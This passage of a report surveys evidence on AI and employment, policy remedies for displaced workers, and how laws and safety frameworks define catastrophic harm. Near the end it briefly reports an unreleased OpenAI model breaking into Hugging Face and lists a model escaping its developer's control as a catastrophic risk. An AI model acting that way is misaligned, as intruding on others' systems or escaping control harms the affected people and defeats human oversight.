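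The adjustment for education is hard to interpret because the jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones graduates do. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, none has more than 35 per cent graduates. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, adjusting for education removes a real distortion, whereas if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, it removes part of AI's own effect. One clue is that the gap also appears in jobs that few graduates do, such as bank teller and office clerk, where poor college teaching can't be the reason.

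The timing also raises doubts. Exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic, and their relative position has since fallen by about 30 percentage points from its 2020 peak. The first 13 points reversed the pandemic gain, and the other 17 came later. According to the Stanford dashboard, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 under the fullest set of adjustments, and earlier declines probably had other causes.

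ADP's clients may not be typical. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13 per cent in the payroll data but only 2 per cent in a large Census Bureau survey, and the survey result was compatible with no gap. The two sources gave very similar results for professional, information and financial firms and differed mostly on schools, hospitals and government. AI may therefore have reduced junior hiring in some office industries but not across the economy.

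### Why other studies find so little

Even a large effect on beginners would barely change national totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 per cent of the payroll sample in 2022, and about 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed groups. If AI caused the entire shortfall, it cut the sample's employment by about 0.9 per cent. Many of those affected will have found other work, so the effect on unemployment would be smaller still.

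This helps explain the results from the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre where Martha Gimbel and her colleagues measured how quickly the mix of occupations in the United States was changing. In the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix changed only slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, and the faster change had started before the release. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), the lab's October 2026 analysis still found no clear link between AI use and employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no widespread job loss, so the two groups disagree less than headlines suggest.

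Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in 2023 and 2024, and matched their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots with workers whose employers did not. They detected no effect of chatbots on pay or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1 per cent.

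Users in the Danish study said they saved about 3 per cent of their time, or roughly an hour a week, which is too little to let most employers cut staff. But they were using the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which mostly answered questions. The agents of late 2026 can carry out a whole project, so the Danish result may already be out of date. In Britain, Bouke Klein Teeselink found that firms whose staff were more exposed to AI had cut jobs, especially junior ones.

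In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market, an awkward finding for Amodei, the company's CEO. McCrory had compared workers whose jobs include many tasks that people use Claude to automate with workers whose jobs include few. Unemployment had not risen faster among those with many such tasks (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*).

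McCrory and Brynjolfsson could both be right, because they measured different things. An experienced accountant who keeps her job and a graduate who wanted to be an accountant but works in a café both count as employed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself has found tentative evidence of slower hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations.

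Two studies of graduates support this explanation. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined the summer of 2026, when Fairlie and Wu thought AI might be common enough at work to affect new graduates. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 rose in June, as it does every year, but no more than usual. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but they again found no significant increase over earlier summers.

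The Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) groups graduates by degree subject. Among those with the most exposed degrees, employment soon after graduation fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. If this group made up a fifth of all graduates and the rest were unaffected, overall graduate employment would fall by only 1 point, which could be hard to detect in a general household survey. Fairlie and Wu's method would also not detect graduates who settled for worse jobs.

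Researchers disagree more directly about pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, reports that real wage growth in highly exposed occupations has fallen by 6.7 per cent since 2023, with no effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the opposite for young workers. The slowdown Edlich and Slok found was largest among low-paid service workers, whose wages had risen unusually fast just after the pandemic, so some of it may be the end of that boom.

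Results can also depend on how researchers measure exposure to AI. One measure might count a hospital clerk as highly exposed because a model could do most of her paperwork, while another might count her as barely exposed because the hospital doesn't allow it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results from several measures, so the choice of measure is probably not the main reason studies disagree about young workers. It matters more in studies that compare broad groups of all ages, where any effect is small.

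### Amodei's forecast so far

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. By January 2026 he spoke only of AI disrupting those jobs, a weaker claim, because an employer can change most of a job's tasks and still pay someone to do it.

Job losses so far are well short of Amodei's forecast. Unemployment of 10 per cent would mean about 17 million people out of work, compared with 6.9 million in November 2026. The closest available measure of entry-level office jobs is payroll data on young workers in occupations exposed to AI. Their employment had fallen by 11 per cent, and some of that fall came before Amodei made his forecast. If the 19 per cent shortfall keeps growing at the pace of the past year, it will reach about 36 per cent by May 2030. The decline would therefore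 have to speed up for the forecast to come true, even if AI has caused all of it so far.

It would still be unfair to call the forecast wrong before May 2030, when the five years end. Unemployment rose from 5 per cent in April 2008 to 10 per cent in October 2009, and a similar rise starting as late as the autumn of 2028 would just fit before the deadline. Lichtenberg argues that McCrory's data should already show some divergence if AI were replacing workers at the pace Amodei described. That is a fair objection if the forecast means steady job losses over five years, but not if it allows for sudden losses near the end.

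The forecast would be hard to score even then, because Amodei said that AI "could" do this, and nobody keeps an official count of entry-level white-collar jobs. The unemployment figure is easier to check, but unemployment could reach 10 per cent for other reasons, such as a banking crisis.

### Layoffs that may wait for a recession

Goldman Sachs expects AI and recessions to be hard to separate. In October 2026 its economist Joseph Briggs estimated that AI could displace up to 9 per cent of workers and that slower hiring could reduce employment by a further 3 per cent. In June he had put the total at 15 million people over a decade (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*).

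That would be about 125,000 people a month if spread evenly. American employers normally lay off around 1.7 million people a month, so the extra layoffs might be hard to notice. But Briggs doesn't expect them to come evenly. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerk and machine operator, held steady when the economy was growing, but it dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and didn't recover afterwards.

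A growing firm can usually find something else for its clerks to do, and dismissing them is expensive and damages goodwill. When sales fall, the firm has to cut staff anyway, and it can choose the jobs that software can do. It then has no reason to refill those jobs when sales recover.

Briggs also studied 25 occupations that earlier technology had disrupted. For every percentage point that national unemployment rose, employment in those occupations fell by an extra 4 per cent over five years. On that pattern, a rise of five points, as in 2008–09, would cut employment in such occupations by an extra 20 per cent. Davis and von Wachter found that workers laid off in a recession also lose more in lifetime earnings than those laid off at other times.

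The 9 per cent figure is less certain than the pattern. In August 2025 Briggs and a colleague had estimated 6 to 7 per cent, with a range of 3 to 14 per cent. Both estimates assume that AI eventually raises productivity by 15 per cent. Amodei expects the economy to grow by that much in a single year, so Goldman's estimate is for a much milder technology than he has in mind. It also doesn't show how long displaced people would be out of work, and in June Briggs had described them as moving to new positions.

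If Briggs is right about timing, low unemployment in 2026 is weak evidence that AI is harmless to jobs, because the United States hasn't had a recession since AI agents became useful.

### What AI can do and what employers use it for

AI's abilities have changed far more than employment has. The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. People judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects at launch. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

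None of the employment studies could have measured the effect of such a system. The payroll data end in June 2026 and the Danish surveys in 2024, and firms take time to adopt a new model.

Costs can also keep AI progress from showing up in the labour market until it passes a threshold. Suppose a client can pay a freelancer $600 for a project, or first spend $20 on an AI attempt and $100 on checking it. If the AI fails, the client still has to hire the freelancer.

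| AI success rate | Average cost of trying AI first | Projects out of 100 that go to freelancers |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2.5% | $705 | 100, because trying AI doesn't pay |
| 20% | $600 | 80 to 100 |
| 41.3% | $472 | 59 |

In this example, AI gets eight times better, from 2.5 to 20 per cent, and freelancers lose no work. Just above 20 per cent, they suddenly lose a fifth of it. Employment data from before that threshold would show no sign of the coming loss.

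McCrory describes AI's abilities as "stubbornly jagged", which is a reason to expect more lasting limits. He says there is no occupation on the Labor Department's list for which Claude handles every task. People who know a subject well also get better results from Claude and recover better when it makes a mistake. That suggests AI needs skilled people to direct it, at least for now.

The index covers only part of what employees do, because its projects start with a written brief, end with a file, and exclude work that depends on dealing with a client or team. An architect, for example, also has to find out what the client wants, persuade the planning office and take responsibility if the roof leaks.

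Delay seems the better explanation for work that resembles the index's projects, because a fixed limit on AI's abilities would have prevented such a rise in 13 months. The evidence is not yet enough to choose between delay and lasting limits for whole jobs. Freelance markets should react first, since clients can stop hiring without laying anyone off. If freelancers' work and pay hold up through 2027 despite systems like Fable 5.2, the case for lasting limits will be much stronger.

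### What forecasters expect

Forecasters who cover the whole American economy don't expect an AI shock in 2027. Carbonaro reports that J.P. Morgan expects unemployment of about 4.1 per cent. The professional forecasters surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia expect an average of 4.3 per cent, and the Congressional Budget Office expects 4.5 per cent. McCrory wrote in July 2026 that he didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. These forecasts are useful for the most likely case, but forecasters rarely predict recessions, which is when Goldman expects the layoffs.

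Berger, a labour economist, is reasonably confident that AI won't keep unemployment as high as it was in 2009–13 for longer than that period lasted. But he expects painful changes within occupations, some of them fast, over years and probably decades. He thinks AI accounts for some, but not all, of the increase in unemployment among young graduates. He also advises readers not to trust confident predictions about the labour market, including his own.

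In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, when AI would reach a much more demanding milestone, outperforming all but the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

Those dates are some 20 years later than Amodei's, but they contradict his jobs forecast less than they seem to. Employers could stop hiring most junior analysts long before AI outperformed the best judges, novelists and advisers to surgeons, because beginners are much easier to match than top professionals. The panel also answered about six months before the 41.3 per cent result on freelance projects.

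## Whether policy could prevent or repair the harm

Governments have about two decades to prepare for AI that outperforms nearly all professionals if the forecasters are right, but only a year or two if Amodei is. In either case, the harm is less grave if governments can use taxes to compensate people for what they lose.

### What full compensation would cost

Suppose an economy produces $100, of which workers earn $60 and owners $40. AI then doubles output to $200 while the workers' share falls to 20 per cent. Workers now earn $40, a third less than before, and owners earn $160. Replacing the $20 that workers lost would take an eighth of the owners' income. The owners would keep $140, three and a half times what they had at the start.

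A government might not have to raise tax rates. If it taxes wages at 30 per cent and capital income at 20 per cent, its revenue rises from $26 to $44, while workers' income after tax falls from $42 to $28. The extra $18 of revenue more than covers the workers' $14 loss, as long as other spending doesn't grow.

The cost depends heavily on growth. In each row below, the labour share has fallen from 60 to 20 per cent.

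| Output (was $100) | Workers' loss before tax | Owners' income | Share of owners' income needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $100 | $40 | $80 | 50% |
| $150 | $30 | $120 | 25% |
| $200 | $20 | $160 | 12.5% |
| $300 | $0 | $240 | 0% |

If people lose their jobs before the growth arrives, compensation is most expensive at the start. An eighth of what owners earn would also be too little if some workers gained, because workers' net loss would then be smaller than the losses that need compensating. That amount would only restore workers' old income, and keeping their old share of a $200 economy would take half of what owners earn.

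Trade policy shows that a country can afford to compensate workers and still fail to do so. Congress set up Trade Adjustment Assistance more than 60 years ago for workers who lost their jobs to imports, but it failed to reach many of them, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). The systems for paying people are also weak. Anthropic's policy framework on job displacement (2026) points out that many American states run unemployment insurance on old computer systems. During the pandemic, these systems took months to handle emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments.

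### Help between jobs

Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one, so unlike unemployment benefit, it starts when a person finds work. Under the American scheme, which is part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the government covers up to half the difference in pay for up to two years. Someone whose pay fell from $40,000 to $32,000 could get $4,000 a year.

Workers qualify for the wage insurance scheme only from the age of 50. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares people just above and just below that cut-off, in a sample of 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, so the paper removes that effect using workers whose firms had applied unsuccessfully for trade assistance. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job in the first two years. Over four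 years they earned over $18,000 more than those who just missed out, who earned about $69,000 on average. The government's savings on unemployment benefit and its extra tax revenue together exceeded the cost of the scheme.

Most of the gain came from going back to work sooner. Eligible workers spent nearly four months less out of work over the four years, but they were no more likely to move to a new industry, and by the end they were no more likely to have a job than other workers. In an earlier study, Hyman and colleagues found that eligible workers eventually earned the same as others or slightly less. So wage insurance shortens unemployment, but it probably wouldn't prevent lasting losses like those laid-off workers suffered in Pennsylvania.

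Wage insurance schemes in Canada and Germany had much weaker results than the American one, though both had rules that kept people out. Canadians had to find full-time work within 26 weeks, and Germans had to apply before they started the new job. A very large scheme might also work less well. Hyman and his co-authors warn in Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024) that employers might offer lower wages if they knew that many applicants would get a subsidy.

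A bigger problem is that wage insurance doesn't help graduates who have never had a job, the people AI seems to have hurt most so far, because they have no previous wage to insure.

Retraining could help graduates too, but its record is mixed. Anthropic's framework cites studies in which short courses tied to particular employers raised incomes significantly, while traditional government programmes had uneven results. The successful courses led to jobs that employers were trying to fill, so retraining a bookkeeper as a paralegal won't help her much if AI is taking over both jobs.

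Governments can also pay firms to keep workers, but firms would have kept most of them anyway. If a firm gets a $10,000 tax credit for each of ten workers and would otherwise have laid off only one, saving that job costs $100,000. Anthropic favours such credits for firms that move workers into new roles, but concedes that the credits can prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud.

If all this fails, people will need income while they look for work. Senator Ron Wyden's bill of October 2026 would let unemployment benefits last 52 weeks, up from a maximum of 26 now, once unemployment reached 8.5 per cent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). The studies that Anthropic cites found little sign that longer benefits led people to stop looking for work during the Great Recession or the pandemic. But the national unemployment rate has reached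 8.5 per cent only twice since the mid-1980s, so the extension could come too late for people whose occupations shrink first.

### Income without a job

A basic income is a regular payment that people receive whether or not they work. Its critics mostly worry that it will lead people to work less, and American researchers have tested many times whether it does.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on one of the larger trials, which gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Recipients' other income fell by about $2,000 a year, but they were still more than $9,000 a year better off than the comparison group. They didn't seem to use the time they gained for other productive activities, such as getting a degree.

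Other trials look more favourable. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute, counts 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 that were randomised and published results on employment, the share of people with a job rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. But only four of the 30 gave money to 500 people or more, and chance can easily skew the results of small trials.

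People can also keep a job but work fewer hours, which a count of jobs would miss. In a City of Alameda trial that gave 150 people $1,000 a month, recipients were less likely than others to work full time and more likely to work part time, though average hours were similar. The Economic Security Project, which campaigns for cash payments, reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60 per cent of the programmes it reviewed. Not all of those programmes were randomised, so some of the rise may be due to the recovery from the pandemic.

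A basic income's effect on how much people work therefore looks small to moderate. The effect also matters least in the situation the policy is meant for, when employers no longer want most people's labour, because the economy then loses little if people offer less of it.

The trials provide much less evidence about what a permanent payment to everyone would do to rents, taxes or politics. *Guaranteed Income Pilots* (Landry, 2024) argues that a permanent, universal programme would have different effects from a short one for a few people, so a pilot is not like a drug trial. Alaska comes closer to such a programme, though its payments are too small to live on. Since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on total employment and slightly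 increased part-time work.

Paying $12,000 a year to each of 340 million Americans would cost about $4 trillion, or 14 per cent of a $30 trillion economy. It would still not be enough for many people who lost an office job. A couple who used to earn $80,000 and who pay $24,000 a year on their loans would have nothing left for food.

### A share in the profits

Governments could give people capital instead of income. The United States opens investment accounts for newborns and puts $1,000 in each. Anthropic wants to extend these accounts to young adults and workers in jobs exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. The accounts can currently hold only index funds, and Anthropic proposes letting them hold shares in AI companies too.

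$1,000 grows to about $2,400 in 18 years at a 5 per cent return. Each person would need $240,000 to earn $12,000 a year at that rate. Anthropic admits that the accounts grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon, and gives this as a reason to start early.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants to move faster, with a bill that would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give Americans shares in those companies, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. Even that might not bring in much per person. If AI companies were worth the $30 trillion that Amodei imagines and made $1 trillion a year in profit, half of that profit would be about $1,500 a year for each American. That would be a useful supplement, but most of the gains from automation would go to the owners of other assets, such as chips, land and the firms that use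 AI.

A broad fund would capture more of those gains and avoid giving the government a reason to protect three particular companies. Amodei already worries that AI investment ties the interests of government and industry together, and a state that owned half of an AI company would lose money by regulating it strictly.

### A tax on automation

Falk and Tsoukalas compare six remedies for excessive automation and conclude that only a tax on automation fully solves it. In their model, firms automate too much because each ignores the sales its rivals lose when it lays off workers. In the earlier example with five firms, each job a firm automates costs the other four $28,000 in sales. A tax of $28,000 per automated job makes the firm take that loss into account, so it automates 35 jobs instead of 63.

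The tax on each automated job is ℓ(1 − 1/N), where ℓ is the total loss of sales from automating that job and N is the number of firms. The firm that automates the job already bears ℓ/N of the loss, and the tax charges it for the rest.

A basic income doesn't work in this model because it raises a firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm automates. A tax on profits reduces both the savings from automating a job and the cost of fitting AI to it by the same percentage, so the 63rd job is still just worth automating. Giving workers shares in the firms helps a little, but even if workers received all the profits, each firm would automate 58 jobs. If four of the five firms agreed to hold back, they would automate 42 jobs each, and any of them could make more money by breaking the agreement.

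Retraining and wage insurance reduce the problem by raising what displaced workers earn. If they lost 25 per cent of their pay instead of the 70 per cent in the example, the right tax would be $10,000. If their new jobs paid 20 per cent more than the old ones, firms would automate too little, and the government should pay them $8,000 for each job they automate. Setting the tax correctly therefore requires knowing how displaced workers will fare, which nobody yet knows for AI.

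When Falk and Tsoukalas write "only", they mean for curbing excessive automation. They say that they ignore the other costs and benefits of each remedy and that they aren't judging every kind of basic income. Someone who cares more about poverty than about excessive automation could accept their whole model and still choose the basic income.

The practical objection to taxing automated jobs is that they are hard to define. If a firm dismisses ten clerks and buys an AI system the same week, the link is clear enough. But the clerks may retire one by one without being replaced, or a start-up may take the firm's customers without ever hiring a clerk. A tax that applied only to layoffs would favour the start-up.

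Falk and Tsoukalas reply that tax authorities can demand payroll and purchasing records, and a rough tax is much better than none. In their model, the loss grows with the square of the excess automation, so a tax that removed half the excess would remove three-quarters of the loss.

Taxing the use of AI is easier. A House bill introduced in August 2026 would charge large AI companies 2 per cent of the value of their tokens, the small units of data that models process, or 3 per cent of their revenue from AI services, whichever is more. The rates would rise with unemployment. In the example, AI does a $100,000 job for $30,000. Even if the full $30,000 went on tokens, a 2 per cent tax would add only $600, compared with the $28,000 needed under the model. A tax that low might raise useful revenue, but it would hardly affect a decision to automate.

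Much higher rates would slow down uses of AI that don't displace anyone. A clinic that used AI to treat patients who had never had a doctor would pay the same rate as an insurer that used it to replace its clerks.

Another option is to tax work less. Bill Gates, who has called for taxes on tokens and robots, complains that the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". An American employer pays a 7.65 per cent payroll tax on most wages and nothing comparable on software. Abolishing that tax would make workers cheaper to employ without requiring a definition of automation, but the government would have to replace the lost revenue.

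### Slowing automation down

Slowing automation can prevent some job losses. If an occupation disappears over 40 years, retirement would be enough to shrink its workforce, but over ten years most of its workers would lose their jobs before they could retire. In Korinek and Suh's model, slower automation can also keep wages growing if some tasks always remain for people.

Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It would support regulations and incentives to "manage the pace of displacement" if unemployment reached about 10 per cent and disruption exceeded the economy's ability to adapt. It wants the rules to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its customers to competitors. A country that slowed down alone would face the same problem, and Anthropic's framework covers only the United States.

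American states have started on a smaller scale. Brookings describes some state policies that require human involvement in automated work and others that create a "right to retraining".

Delay is expensive if Amodei is right about growth. With growth of 10 per cent a year, holding a $30 trillion economy still for one year would cost about $3 trillion of output and set back any medical advances by a year. That is a lot to give up if governments could compensate people instead, but delay looks more reasonable if they can't or won't.

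### Amodei's plans and the bills in Congress

In his January essay, Amodei addressed most of his suggestions to companies and rich people. He said AI companies should collect better data and steer customers towards doing more with the same staff. Employers should find new roles for people, and may one day be rich enough to keep paying staff whose work no longer has any economic value. The wealthy should give more away. He thought government would eventually have to act, through progressive taxes on everyone or on AI companies in particular. He told billionaires they would get a bad tax "designed by a mob" if they didn't support a well-designed one.

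By June, Amodei favoured a larger role for government. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for wage insurance, tax incentives against layoffs and training grants. If demand for labour fell permanently, he would add a basic income or capital accounts. Higher taxes on capital gains or on "relevant companies" could fund the basic income. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also committed $200 million, with few details.

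Anthropic's framework, published at the same time, ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At about 5 per cent, it recommends capital accounts and help with changing jobs. At about 10 per cent, it adds longer unemployment benefits, and monthly payments for people who have used up their benefits or never found a first job. If unemployment rises above any previous peak, it discusses basic income, public funds and new taxes, but Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies".

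Anthropic's plan is vaguest about the case that would make economic disruption a danger to civilisation. The company may simply be honest about how little anyone knows, but it would also have to pay some of the taxes it hasn't chosen yet, though it says it is willing to pay its fair share. Its earlier list of ideas, which it did not necessarily endorse, suggested considering automation taxes once AI had cut wages and jobs for large parts of the workforce. The June framework reserves levies on AI use for the most extreme case.

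The unemployment rate may also be a poor trigger for policy. The missing jobs for young people have hardly affected it, and Anthropic recommends watching wages, participation and the labour share as well. The rate also doesn't show whether a shock is temporary, and some remedies for a temporary shock could do harm in a permanent one. For example, paying firms to keep their staff ties income more closely to employment when people may need income without a job.

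In its November 2026 plan, *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, calls the uncertainty about AI "no excuse" for failing to help workers now. The center had already concluded from the failures of trade assistance that help must be fast, match the size of the disruption and let workers choose their own path.

Congress had many bills to consider by the autumn, a lot of them about training (CBS News gives an overview). One bill would create a trust fund for workers (Senator Mark Kelly, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026).

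| Bill or sponsors | Main proposal | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Longer unemployment benefits in bad times, for more kinds of worker | Blake |
| Casar, Foushee and Jacobs | Tax on AI companies that rises with unemployment, to fund jobs in building and care | Osmonbekov |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | Trust fund for workers, paid for by companies that gain most from AI | Senator Mark Kelly |
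| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | One-time 50% tax on three AI companies, with shares for the public | Osmonbekov |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Better tracking of AI layoffs and a study of rapid retraining | Osmonbekov |
| Gottheimer and Lawler | Tax credit for 30% of AI training costs, up to $2,500 per worker a year | Osmonbekov |

The last two are the cheapest and have sponsors from both parties. The investment accounts for children are already law, though Congress didn't create them to deal with AI.

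### What payments can't replace

Amodei thinks people's need for purpose is ultimately more important than their need for income, and that policy can't supply purpose directly. Some evidence suggests that money isn't enough. Vivalt and colleagues found that people who received $1,000 a month reported higher well-being in the first year, but the difference then disappeared. Lost earnings also seem to explain only part of the rise in deaths after a layoff, so replacing them might not prevent the rest.

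Retired people show that life without paid work can be good, but most of them chose or expected it. For those who want a job, governments could pay for more work in care, teaching and construction, as Anthropic and the House bill both propose. If AI companies took in $3 trillion a year, a 3 per cent tax on their revenue would raise $90 billion, enough for about a million jobs at $90,000 each. But at 10 per cent unemployment, about 17 million Americans would be out of work.

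Compensation is even less likely to reach people in other countries. In the opening example, restoring workers' income took 10 per cent of output, whereas rich countries give about 0.3 per cent of their national income in foreign aid. If an American AI system replaces a call centre in Manila, the Philippine government loses tax revenue just when its people need help, and no American government has promised to replace that revenue. According to the International Labour Organization, only 52 per cent of the world's population has any social protection.

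Within a country, payments last only as long as those in power agree to them, and people who live on them cannot strike to protect them. Property may be a little safer than a yearly payment, since a government would have to seize it rather than simply cut a benefit. Alaska's dividend is popular and goes to nearly every resident, yet in 2016 the governor cut it by about half to save money, and the state's highest court upheld the cut. In 2018, Alaskans elected a governor who promised to pay it in full, but most dividends since then have still been smaller than the old formula would have given.

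## How laws, laboratories and surveys classify economic harm

Dividends and benefits help people after they have lost their income. For some AI dangers, governments and companies try to act earlier by testing models before release. Many of the rules that determine which dangers require testing measure harm partly in money, so they might seem to cover economic harm already.

When rules on catastrophic AI risk count harm in money, the figure usually measures the damage from a particular incident. If hackers use AI to shut down a port for a week, the economic damage is the cost of that incident, such as spoiled cargo and repairs, and someone is to blame for it. If the port gradually replaces its clerks with AI, nobody has broken a law, the harm has no specific date, and the port's profits probably rise. Most of the rules leave out this second kind of harm, economic disruption.

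### California's billion-dollar threshold

California's law SB 53 requires large AI developers to assess catastrophic risks from their models and publish how they manage them. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, a risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of "more than 50 people", or to over $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must come from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

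- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

Mass job loss would not count because the deaths would not occur in a single incident, even though it could easily cause enough of them. At the rates seen among laid-off men in Pennsylvania, 12,500 to 25,000 layoffs would lead to about 50 extra deaths in the first year.

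The money test has a similar problem. The law counts intangible property, but a salary someone expected to earn next year probably isn't property. Shares are property, and a software company's shares could lose billions of dollars in value in a day if a new model did the same work for less, but the model would still have done none of the three things on the list.

This seems deliberate. In the law's opening findings, the legislators describe catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", and job losses caused by a model that does a clerk's work well come from neither. A developer therefore has no duty under SB 53 to assess how its models will affect jobs. From 2027 a state department will review some of the law's definitions every year, including that of "frontier model", but "catastrophic risk" is not among them in AGORA's copy of the law.

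### OpenAI's definition of severe harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release, has a higher threshold. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage". Its wording is looser, though, because the economic damage doesn't have to be to property or come from a single incident.

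Job loss could reach that level. Davis and von Wachter's figures imply that a man earning $50,000 a year loses $70,000 if he is laid off when the economy is strong. If three million workers each lost that much, the total would be $210 billion. OpenAI doesn't specify whether to subtract what other people gain, and neither do Bostrom and Cirkovic for their 10-trillion-dollar threshold.

Size is only one of five criteria that a danger has to meet before OpenAI tests for it routinely.

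| Criterion | What it requires | Does mass job loss meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the model to the harm | Yes |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | Partly, since they can't show how firms will use the model |
| Severe | Harm above the threshold | Probably |
| Net new | Impossible at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Probably |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly repair it | Mostly not |

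The last criterion is the biggest obstacle. Layoffs usually spread over months or years, and governments can choose to replace much of the lost income. If people permanently lost political power as a result, the harm would meet this criterion, but a test on a model could hardly measure that loss.

OpenAI routinely tests its models for three abilities: helping to make biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI itself. A model reaches the first threshold for self-improvement if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. A similar test for accountants would be a fairly good measure of how exposed their jobs are to AI. But OpenAI tests for self-improvement because faster AI research could create dangers more quickly than the company can deal with them.

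OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). An unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI had found that its Astra model might have reached the highest threshold for hacking. OpenAI was still using the old framework on 1 September, when it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that threshold. A new version could include economic harm, but both events that led to the rewrite were about cybersecurity.

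### Where job loss appears on the main lists

Researchers who classify AI risks usually include job loss. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and puts effects on the labour market in the last group, next to risks to human autonomy. Unlike the 2025 edition, it leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems, but it still covers labour markets.

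The report includes economic harms without forecasting mass unemployment. According to Computer Weekly, it describes a disagreement between people who expect new jobs to offset the losses and people who expect much lower employment and wages.

In European Union law, "systemic risk" instead covers large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models, including deliberate attacks. According to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for such models lists four risks that companies must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies are also supposed to look for other risks. The code tells them to consider economic security and concentration of power, but it doesn't mention unemployment.

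A company could therefore decide that job loss is a systemic risk, but it has little reason to do so. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company complies with the European code and SB 53, covers only the same four risks.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies risks separately by cause and by severity. It treats mass unemployment as a systemic risk, because many people's decisions could cause it without anyone intending it. It also gives mass unemployment as an example of a catastrophic risk, one that affects huge numbers of people but allows eventual recovery. Concentration of power and the lock-in of values have their own headings, and a totalitarian regime that nobody could remove would be an existential risk. The two economic harms that worry Amodei, mass unemployment and concentrated power, could therefore differ in severity.

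Grey and Segerie class a risk as catastrophic once it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people, and their historical examples include the Black Death. Putting unemployment in the same class makes sense if severity depends on how many people are affected, but it obscures how much worse it is to die of plague than to lose a job.

The AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled from earlier lists, sorts more than 1,600 risks into seven domains. One domain is socioeconomic and environmental harm, which includes inequality, worse jobs and the concentration of power. The repository is a catalogue, so the inclusion of a risk is not evidence that it is severe.

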